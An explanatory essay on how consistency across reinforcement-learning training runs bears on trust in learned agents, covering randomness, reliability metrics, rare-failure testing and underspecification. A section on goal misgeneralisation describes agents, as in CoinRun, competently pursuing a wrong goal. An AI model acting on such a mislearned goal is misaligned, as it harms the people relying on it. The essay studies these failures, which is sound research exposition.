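# Why consistent training matters when deciding whether to trust a learned agent

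## What is a learned agent, and what does it mean to rely on one?

A learned agent is a program that gets its behaviour from training on rewards rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score better. Such programs have learned to play Atari video games from the raw screen image, to move simulated bodies, and to play Go at a superhuman level.

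Training involves chance, so two agents trained with the same code in the same environment can earn the same average score and still act differently in a situation where a mistake does serious harm. Someone deciding whether to use one of them can test the finished agent, and can also ask whether repeating the training produces similar agents, whether progress was steady, and whether the agent still avoids dangers it met early on. It is not obvious how much the answers should add to the test results.

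### A delivery robot and its training

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a university campus, with one busy road between the depot and the dormitories. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which consists of its position, what its cameras detect and whether it is carrying a parcel. It takes an *action*, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule its designers chose. In this example, the robot gains 20 points for delivering a parcel, loses 1 for each minute on the way and loses 500 for a collision.

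One trip from depot to door is an *episode*, and the total reward over the episode is the *return*, which is 14 for a six-minute delivery and 8 for a twelve-minute one. The *expected return* is the average return over many episodes. The road crossing is a *hazard*, a situation that can lead to serious harm unless the robot acts correctly. A collision there would be a *catastrophe*, the harmful outcome.

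The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses its action in each state. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return. Many algorithms give less weight to rewards that come late. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return of an episode that begins at step j and lasts T steps as

G_j = R_{j+1} + γR_{j+2} + … + γ^(T−1)R_{j+T}

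where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is the plain total. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the 200th step counts for about 13.5% of its face value, so the robot has a reason to hurry even without a charge for each minute.

Deep Q-learning, the algorithm that Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dissect, is one way to find such a policy. The network estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the return to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate. Every step the robot makes leaves a record of four items (state, action, reward, next state) in the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that typically holds the latest million steps. Again and again the algorithm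 draws a small random batch of records, a *minibatch*, and for each one compares the current estimate Q(s, a) with a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward in the record, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the robot there, and an older copy of the network supplies the values. The update shrinks the squared gap between estimate and target. Suppose the robot is at the kerb and the network gives "go" a value of 11. The robot goes, loses 1 point for the time taken, and reaches a state where the older copy gives the best action a value of 5. With γ = 1 the target is −1 + 5 = 4, so the update moves the estimate for "go" from 11 towards 4. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, and some keep no buffer. If the buffer has limited size, records of a rare hazard eventually drop out of it, and the network may then lose what it learned from them, which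 is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*.

The code, environment, reward and settings make up the *recipe*, which is everything that determines this procedure apart from chance. One execution of the recipe is a *training run*, which produces one final policy. During the run, engineers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*. If the network's weights stop changing once the robot goes into service, the robot has a *frozen policy*. Each trip it makes under that policy is a *rollout*.

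Patterson and colleagues compare studying learned agents to running rats through a maze in a laboratory. A recipe, which they call a "fully-specified algorithm", is like a subspecies, and each trained agent is like one rat. Researchers test many rats and average the results because they want to learn about the subspecies, whereas a campus that buys a delivery robot gets a single trained agent.

### Where chance enters

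Nagarajan and colleagues list five sources of chance that most implementations share, including the network's random initial weights, which make two robots differ before either has moved. During training, the robot also explores by sometimes acting at random to find out what happens. In the standard schedule for deep Q-learning, every action is random at the start, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames. The minibatches are random draws from the buffer, and the environment also varies by chance, as traffic, rain and students do in the campus case. For physical robots, *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2019) also lists sensor delays.

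The last source is the hardware. Most networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next. Because of rounding, a different order can change the last digits of the sums.

Several of these sources affect other kinds of machine learning too. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) traces differences between trained image classifiers to the initial weights, the order of the training data and the GPU. But an image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, while a reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting. If one robot first reaches the crossing when the road is empty, and another meets a van, the first may head for the road more often and the second may avoid it, and from then on they gather different experience. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect and think it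 makes reinforcement learning unusually sensitive to small chance differences.

A computer's random numbers come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each random process in their program its own seed and switched the GPU to deterministic arithmetic, so that repeated runs end with exactly the same weights. This holds only on the same hardware and software, since a different GPU design or a new version of a software library can change the result even with the same seeds.

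They use *replicability* for getting the same numbers again, and *reproducibility* for getting the same qualitative result when the repetition differs in minor ways. The difference matters to a buyer. Fixing the seed helps with finding bugs and checking other people's claims, and the survey of real-world robots recommends it for reported experiments, but it doesn't make the training recipe any less variable. A vendor who trains twice with the same seed and presents two identical robots has shown that the program is deterministic, but not what another seed would have produced.

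### Three places where behaviour can vary

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variation: between rollouts of a fixed policy, over time within a training run, and between training runs. For each, they propose one measure of the spread and one of how bad the worst cases are.

The rollouts, the robot's individual trips, are what will affect people on the campus. If the operator freezes the policy and sends the robot down the same route a hundred times, the trips will differ because the traffic differs and some policies choose among actions at random. The operator can observe this variation directly, at least for events common enough to occur in a hundred trips.

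Variation over time occurs while the robot is learning that policy. From one checkpoint to the next, performance may climb steadily, or it may drop sharply and recover. *Stability within a run* means that such drops and swings are small. Every drop puts people and parcels at risk if the robot learns on the real campus. Learning in simulation harms nobody, but the quality of the final policy may depend on when somebody stopped the run. Chan and colleagues point out that engineers then have to save and test checkpoints more often to catch a good one. A robot that keeps learning in service also varies in this way on the street, unlike one with a frozen policy.

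To see how runs differ, the vendor has to repeat the whole recipe with new seeds and compare the final policies. *Consistency across runs* is how similar those policies are. Chan and colleagues also allow comparisons in which settings or details of the code vary along with the seed, so a buyer who reads that a method is "consistent" should ask what the vendor allowed to vary. When consistency is low, the vendor has to search through many runs to find a good policy, and the robot on offer may be an unusually good result. Consistency also matters when the vendor retrains the robot for a new camera or a changed map. The campus then receives a newly trained policy, and its good experience with the old robot applies to the new one only to the extent that the recipe gives similar results each time.

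The word "run" is ambiguous in this literature. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask whether agents behave consistently "across runs", meaning repeated executions, or rollouts, of one finished agent. A good result on rollouts is no evidence of what training the agent a second time would have produced.

### Reliability, trust and warranted trust

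Reliability is a property of the system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, uses an international standard's definition, under which a system is reliable if it can do its job without failing over a stated period and in stated conditions. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the basis for other characteristics, such as safety and security.

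Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. For the delivery robot, consistency means that repeated trips under the same conditions have similar results. Robustness means that a failed sensor or a repainted kerb has little effect on its performance. Predictability means that the robot's stated confidence matches its actual success, and safety means that its failures are mild. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

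None of this is the same as being good at the job. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Ten successful deliveries out of ten give a score of 1, nine give 0.64 and five give 0. Zero also gives 1, because a robot that always fails is perfectly consistent. They leave safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well.

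All of these quantities describe the robot in service, and an operator could measure every one without a second training run. Consistency of training is therefore at most evidence about the robot's reliability in this sense, not part of it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automatic systems, defines trust as a person's attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The review treats reliance as behaviour, so an operator may trust a system and still not use it because they lack the time to switch it on. Lee and See report that the most widely used definition is from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. That definition suits a deployment decision better, since the manager who approves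 the robot is declaring a willingness to depend on it.

People can trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants, and Lee and See give an example of each. Trusting a system beyond what it can do leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trusting it too little leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and undermined their potential benefit. Lee and See also want trust to be specific. A person may have good grounds to trust the robot on footpaths but poor grounds to trust it at the crossing.

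Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust is always trust in some explicit contract, for instance that the robot will not enter the road in front of a car. A system is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which they propose testing by secretly making the system worse and checking whether trust falls. If the manager is confident in the robot because its control panel looks good, that confidence will remain when a bad policy replaces the original, so it was unwarranted even if the original robot never hurt anybody.

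A manager who has never looked inside the network has to rely on outward evidence, and Jacovi and colleagues observe that trust based on such evidence is trust in the evaluation. Trials on quiet Sunday mornings give the manager little reason to trust the robot on a busy Monday.

In practice, "warranted" can only mean that the evidence supports the trust, and good evidence can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust distinguishes justified trust, which minimises the danger of trusting, from well-grounded trust, which eliminates it. For a learned agent in an open environment, justified trust is the realistic aim.

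### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into three categories, which they credit to earlier work by Lee and Moray. *Performance* is what the system does now and has done in the past. *Process* is how it operates, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. In Lee and See's table of earlier studies of trust, reliability usually falls under performance, while consistency falls under process, next to integrity and openness. Predictability counts as performance in their text but appears once under process in the table.

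The robot's record of trips is evidence of performance. Consistency across training runs is mainly evidence about process, although this stretches the category. In Lee and See's table, consistency means that a person sticks to acceptable principles, and the automation they had in mind ran on algorithms that an engineer could read and explain to an operator. The robot runs on weights that nobody can read in that way. Here the process is the training recipe that produced the weights, and repeating it helps show whether it produces competent robots regularly or by luck. Similarly, Lee and See note that the public trusts engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, whatever the ability of the particular engineer.

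They also hold that the grounds support one another. People can infer something about the process from observed performance, and can estimate performance if they understand the process. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds, but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. A manager with both a clean trial record and a consistent recipe is therefore better placed than one with the trial record alone, provided that both kinds of evidence concern the same contract.

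Consistent training helps least in judging whether an agent suits its purpose. If the designers built the robot for a campus and the buyer wants it for a city centre, ten matching training runs on the campus do not show that it will work in the city. Matching runs can also hide a fault in the reward. If the designers forgot to penalise forcing cyclists off the path, all ten robots might learn to do it while earning excellent returns and agreeing perfectly with each other.

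## How can two policies with the same reward deserve different trust?

Suppose a vendor offers the campus two delivery robots. Policy A earns a return of 100 in every episode. Policy B is slightly faster and earns 101 in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other it crashes and earns 0. B's expected return is 0.99 × 101 = 99.99, practically the same as A's. A test of 100 episodes would be too short to detect the difference, because B's average in such a test typically differs from its true value by about 1, a hundred times the gap between the two policies. A buyer who looked only at average return would have no reason to prefer A.

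Now suppose B crashes once in 10,000 episodes. Its expected return rises to 100.99, so a ranking by average return puts it ahead of A. The chance that 100 test episodes contain no crash is 0.9999^100, or about 99%, and in that case B scores 101 every time. A tester would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Even with a harsher penalty that sets the return for a crash at −9,899 and lowers B's expected return to exactly 100, about 99 out of 100 of the 100-episode tests would still show an average of 101.

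Rare disasters are one of four reasons equal reward can hide an important difference between policies. The reward may also leave out something people care about, the policies may act differently in situations that training did not cover, or one policy's results may vary more from rollout to rollout.

### Failures too rare for random testing

Failure rates this low do occur in trained agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to drive a simulated car and five to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000. A tester who started it from random positions would need to run more episodes than it was trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall.

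Their alternative uses the training record. Agents fail often early in training, so the researchers saved each starting position along with the stage of training and the outcome. They trained a neural network on these records to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting position x. To find failures in the final agent, the search program draws a batch of starting positions and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating until the agent fails. The median search took 33 episodes for the humanoid and 5 for the car, while random testing needed 110,000 and 1,000.

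A search that favours hard cases will overstate how often the agent fails in normal use. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues weight each trial:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(x_t) / q(x_t)] · C_t

P̂ is the estimated failure rate, n is the number of trials, p(x) is how often starting position x occurs normally, q(x) is how often the search tries it, and C_t is 1 if trial t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. If the search tries an awkward position 50 times as often as it normally occurs, each fall from there counts as a fiftieth of a fall. This method took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing took 510,000.

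They also compared 50 checkpoints of the humanoid policy. After half a million random test episodes, 36 had never fallen, so the random tests gave no grounds for choosing among those 36. The targeted method distinguished them and led to a policy more than three times as robust.

The search relies on the assumption that weak early agents fail in similar ways to the final one, so it could miss a fault that appears only late in training. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the positions that had caused failures in training, but for one humanoid agent this found no failures. The agent had learned to cope with those positions but still fell from others.

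*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two faults in earlier evaluations of such searches. Some relied on failure labels from training, although the final agent might handle the same situations. Some started the search from known failures, so a method could get credit for finding them again. *DreamTest* reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures. Under these rules, its own method, which predicts failures by simulating rollouts in a learned model of the environment, found more new failures on average than competing methods across three benchmarks. Targeted search therefore still helps find failures, but testers should be wary of success rates from studies that skipped these checks. Outdated labels do not affect the search times in Uesato and colleagues, who ran the final agent until it failed.

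For cases where the tester doesn't know where the failures are, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes starting with the most difficult tasks and, if those expose nothing, spreading the tests evenly over the range of possible inputs. The reasoning is that failures tend to form connected regions, and evenly spread tests are less likely to miss a large region than tests that happen to cluster.

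### What the reward leaves out

A reward measures what its designers chose to measure. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. If the robot always takes the same route to gather the ingredients, the person in the kitchen learns to expect that route. If it changes route at random, it may earn the same return but endanger somebody carrying hot coffee.

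The clearest numbers come from outside reinforcement learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained five copies of the language model BERT with different random seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models performed about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ones. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to a sentence about a man and to one about a woman, and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between this gender gap and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and a model's accuracy on the main task gave little indication of how high its correlation would be. The task score didn't measure stereotyping,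 so how strongly a model's ratings followed gender stereotypes depended on the random seeds.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that learn from rewards. Its training method, QED, makes the policies from separate runs behave more alike and narrows the spread of their returns. One of its motivating cases is a language model whose tone or safety might change after a routine update. Making runs more alike would not correct a faulty reward, though, since ten robots that all force cyclists off the path already behave alike.

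### Situations that training did not cover

D'Amour and colleagues call a training recipe *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform equally well on new data of the kind used in training. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations imply that infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 12% in the second. The starting point of the fitting procedure determines which version the computer returns.

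A neural network has millions of such unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. On the usual test images, average accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer would have considered the copies interchangeable. When the images were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on normal images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

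Small test sets can also make results vary, and the researchers checked for this in two medical systems. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, sampling noise could explain most of the apparent variation across skin types, except possibly for one type.

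Those models classify images, but researchers had already begun making similar comparisons between game-playing agents. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released frozen policies from seven algorithms, including some saved when they reached human-level scores, so that others could compare policies with similar performance. In the paper's tests, adding noise to the screen image reduced scores faster for some kinds of algorithm than for others.

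*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same thing in robots that learn in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. With some random seeds, the policy learns to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This works in simulation but needs such precise timing that it tends to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore train several policies with different seeds, disturb each one's actions at random in simulation, and keep the policy that succeeds most often. They report that the success rate under these disturbances correlates well with performance on the real robot.

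A policy can also fail in a new situation while remaining highly skilled. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so a policy of going to the coin and a policy of going right would earn the same reward on every level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

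Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and define it by two conditions. The policy earns little reward in the new environment, and on average p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here τ is the path the policy takes, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path for an agent pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a range of policies not optimised for any goal. In a small grid world where they could calculate both, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck, the probability was 0.07. They consider the goal-directed failure potentially worse, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad states. They also stress that the reward was not at fault, because it was given only for touching the coin.

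In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, copies trained with different seeds disagreed under stress, and that disagreement was a warning. In CoinRun, the training data also left the goal open, but the misdirected behaviour was consistent across several seeds because something in the algorithm pushed every run towards the same wrong goal. Disagreement between runs is therefore good evidence that training left something undetermined, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did not.

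### Results that vary from one rollout to the next

Even in the environment where it trained, a policy's results may be steady or erratic. Flageat and colleagues call the steadiness *policy reproducibility*. One version of their breakfast robot cooks a superb meal 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, and another cooks a decent meal every day, for the same expected return. To let the user decide how much steadiness is worth, they recommend ranking policies by the *lower confidence bound* (LCB), a score borrowed from optimisation:

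LCB(π) = P_π − α σ_π

P_π is the expected return of policy π, σ_π measures the spread of its returns, and α is a number the user picks. With α = 0 the score is the expected return, and a larger α penalises spread more. For σ they prefer the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the typical distance of a return from the median return.

They tested policies from four algorithms on simulated walking robots, with ten seeds per algorithm and 256 rollouts per policy. Two of these, SAC and TD3, are widely used reinforcement learning methods. Evolution strategies (ES) randomly change a network's weights and move towards the changes that score well. R-ES is a variant that also rewards a small spread. The results below are for a four-legged robot with noise in its actions. The last column applies the formula to the other two with α = 20.

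| Algorithm | Expected return | MAD | LCB at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 6,752 | 119.2 | 4,367 |
| TD3 | 5,003 | 107.9 | 2,844 |
| ES | 4,349 | 0.9 | 4,332 |
| R-ES | 4,790 | 0.6 | 4,779 |

R-ES ranks above SAC when steadiness is given this much weight, even though SAC has a much higher expected return. But the advantage of evolution strategies depends on the task. On a second simulated robot, plain ES had a larger spread than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise.

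MAD also has a serious drawback for anyone worried about disasters. Flageat and colleagues picked it because outliers hardly affect it, but a rare crash is an outlier. Nearly all of Policy B's returns equal its median of 101, so its MAD is 0 whether it crashes once in 100 episodes or once in 10,000. At the lower crash rate, its LCB is 100.99 for every value of α, so B beats A however cautious the buyer is. The standard deviation, which the paper also allows, works better when crashes are frequent. With α = 1, B scores 89.94 if it crashes once in 100 episodes, but 99.98, almost level with A's 100, if it crashes once in 10,000. The LCB suits everyday unevenness, but conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, measures bad outcomes more directly.

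Recent studies of computer-use agents use a different score for the same purpose. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate from the share of tasks that an agent completes on all n attempts. Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time but differ on the second measure. With five attempts per task, an agent that always completes six tasks out of ten and never completes the other four scores 60%, while an agent with a 60% chance on every attempt scores 0.6^5, or about 8%. An operator can learn which tasks to give the first agent. The second resembles an example from Rabanser and colleagues, in which an agent approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two.

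Variation between rollouts also makes it easy to see differences that aren't there. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests four methods for teaching a low-cost robot arm from demonstrations. With ten trials per policy, two policies have to differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. Two successes against eight gives p = 0.02, while one against six gives p = 0.06. For one method, policies trained with four different seeds differed no more than expected by chance. For another, SmolVLA, policies trained with different seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. This was apparently because some had learned more of the idle pause at the start of the demonstrations.

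### Would a better reward or a wider test remove the difference?

An obvious reply is that the problem is an incomplete reward or too few tests, not reward itself, and that the two policies will no longer look equal once the designers or testers correct this. For frozen policies, this must be right in principle. Two policies that choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation will do equally well in use, although they could still diverge after one more training update. Any difference that affects the campus must therefore show up in some test, and designers can write a reward that penalises it.

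CoinRun supports the reply. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A later replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which an agent keeps learning in the new levels without any information about reward.

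However, the fix was easy because the researchers already knew what to vary. CoinRun automatically generates levels with different layouts and obstacles, but this variety did not prevent the problem as long as the coin stayed at the right. The amount of variety needed also differs from task to task. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the policy kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, but the training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal.

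*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to spare designers the guesswork by training a policy to minimise its largest expected regret. *Regret* is the gap between the return a policy earns on a level and the best possible return there. The paper argues that maximising the lowest expected return instead remains open to goal misgeneralisation. For example, every policy scores zero on an impossible level, so the lowest return is zero for both a coin-seeker and an agent that just runs right. Regret on that level is also zero for both, so the levels with misplaced coins determine which policy has the larger maximum regret. The method still needs a level generator that can misplace the coin.

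D'Amour and colleagues give the reply some further support. They studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, and found that copies of it reacted differently when the researchers shifted the time of day in the data. Removing the time information altogether did not reduce ordinary accuracy, so a known fault of this kind may be easy to correct. But they also found that results on one stress test were usually a poor guide to results on another. A good result on a wider test is therefore weak evidence about hazards its designers did not include.

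Rare failures are hard to rule out because they take so many tests to find. Uesato and colleagues consider a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying. Targeted search in a simulator can cut the number of trials enormously, but only helps if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause real crashes.

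Running more rollouts establishes how much a policy's ordinary results vary, and training can reduce that variation, as R-ES does. But more rollouts cannot determine the value of α. Given the same complete set of results for two robots, a campus that moves parcels and a hospital that moves blood samples may reasonably choose different ones.

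## How is consistency across training runs measured, and how many runs are enough?

The tests described so far examine a finished policy, but measuring consistency across runs means repeating the training. Researchers used to do very little of this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) lists seven earlier papers with the number of runs behind their results. Four used three or five runs, one used between three and nine, and two averaged only their best runs.

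### Ten runs with identical settings

Henderson and colleagues trained four common algorithms to move simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They changed one part of the training setup at a time, including the network size, the reward scale and the code, and ran each version five times. Some changes that look minor had large effects. PPO, a widely used algorithm, had an average return of 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one. Three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task with the same network size.

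"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves were so far apart that a t-test, a standard check for a difference between averages, gave p = 0.0016, as if the groups came from different algorithms. That p-value probably makes the split look rarer than it was, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split comes up about 0.8% of the time. Still, someone who saw only one group would have formed a very different opinion of TRPO from someone who saw only the other.

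*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two algorithms that perform equally well on HalfCheetah. With five runs of each, a test found a significant difference in returns (p = 0.031), with a 95% interval of 259 to 1,564 for the gap. A test with the usual 5% threshold makes this mistake in one of every twenty such comparisons, even when all its assumptions hold.

Runs can also agree closely on bad behaviour. On Swimmer, a simulated body in a water-like medium, PPO's five runs averaged a return of 107, with a narrow 95% interval of 101 to 118. Henderson and colleagues point out that the body can earn about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. They therefore want researchers to show what the policy does as well as its returns.

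### Spread and worst cases

Chan and colleagues measure variation between runs and between rollouts in the same two ways, and use related measures for changes over time within a run. For the spread they use the *interquartile range* (IQR), the width of the middle half of the results:

IQR = Q₇₅ − Q₂₅

Q₇₅ is the 75th percentile, the value that three-quarters of the results do not exceed, and Q₂₅ is the 25th. For the bad cases they use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance:

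CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

The value at risk, VaR_α(X), is the cutoff for the worst share α of results X, such as the worst 10%. CVaR is the average of all results at or below that cutoff. X is the performance of one training run when we measure consistency across runs, or the return from one rollout when we measure the steadiness of a finished policy.

Chan and colleagues smooth each training curve before they calculate the IQR across runs, so that short-term jitter within a run doesn't count as a difference between runs. They chose the IQR over the standard deviation because the distributions of training results are often far from bell-shaped. Many have two peaks, one near the starting level and one near the level of a fully trained agent.

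One study trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated bodies, then gave every final policy 30 rollouts. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had about the same median performance, which was the best of the five. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, including both measures across runs, but both algorithms did relatively poorly on variation between rollouts. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always significantly. The algorithms with the best median performance were therefore not always the most reliable, and an algorithm's reliability could differ from one measure to another.

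A small example shows why they use two measures. Suppose Recipe A's ten runs score 88 once, 89 once, 90 five times and 91 three times, while Recipe B's ten runs score 98 nine times and 18 once.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Median | 90 | 98 |
| Interquartile range | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 25.3 |
| CVaR at 10% | 88 | 18 |

For A, the 25th percentile is 90 and the 75th is 90.75, three-quarters of the way from 90 to 91, so the IQR is 0.75. For B, both percentiles are 98, so the IQR is 0. By this measure B looks more consistent, even though it sometimes produces a useless robot. B's IQR would still be 0 if two runs had failed, but would jump to 60 if three had. CVaR at 10% reveals even one failure here, because it averages the worst tenth of the runs, which is a single run.

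B also stands out by its standard deviation, but that measure treats unusually high and unusually low scores alike. A recipe that scored 82 nine times and 162 once would have the same mean and standard deviation as B, but its worst run would score 82.

CVaR is hard to estimate from a small set of runs, because very few of them will be bad. If the vendor had stopped before B's failure, B's CVaR would have been 98. It takes at least 100 runs for even one to fall in the worst 1%. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* describes CVaR as the average of the worst runs and reports it at 1% for a tiny task, a grid with 25 positions. The algorithms learned from a fixed dataset that an existing policy had collected. Standard reinforcement learning improved on that policy on average, but the worst 1% of its runs showed it to be unreliable.

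Some popular statistics leave out the bad runs by design. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is about 90 for A and 98 for B. This suits its main purpose of summarising results over many games when a few are trivial or nearly impossible. Patterson and colleagues warn against using it to hide failures on a single task. They saw rare but catastrophic failures of deep Q-learning in nearly every environment they tried. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff in every episode.

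A limit on episode length can also make bad runs look better than they are. In MountainCar, an agent has to rock a car up a hill and loses a point for every step it takes. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent training algorithms, reports that a run of its best program either solves the task at about −130 or fails at exactly −200. Failed runs can't score lower because the episode ends after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues trained a different algorithm on this task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With the shorter limits, average performance looked much better and runs varied much less. To judge how bad a failed run is, a buyer therefore needs to know whether the score has a minimum.

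### Differences between policies and noise in the tests

The score of a run is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts, so scores vary even if all the policies are equally good. If the testers give each policy m independent rollouts, the variance of the scores is

variance of scores = variance between policies + (variance between rollouts) / m

Suppose ten robots each have a 50% chance of succeeding on any trip, and the vendor tests each on ten trips. The standard deviation of their measured success rates will typically be around 16 percentage points, even though the training recipe is perfectly consistent. With 1,000 trips per robot, it falls to about 1.6 points.

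When only a few trials per training run are practical, counting a specific failure can help distinguish real differences between runs from chance. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, four SmolVLA policies, each trained with a different seed on 200 demonstrations, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten trials. These success counts alone are borderline evidence of a real difference. But the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 trials, respectively, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

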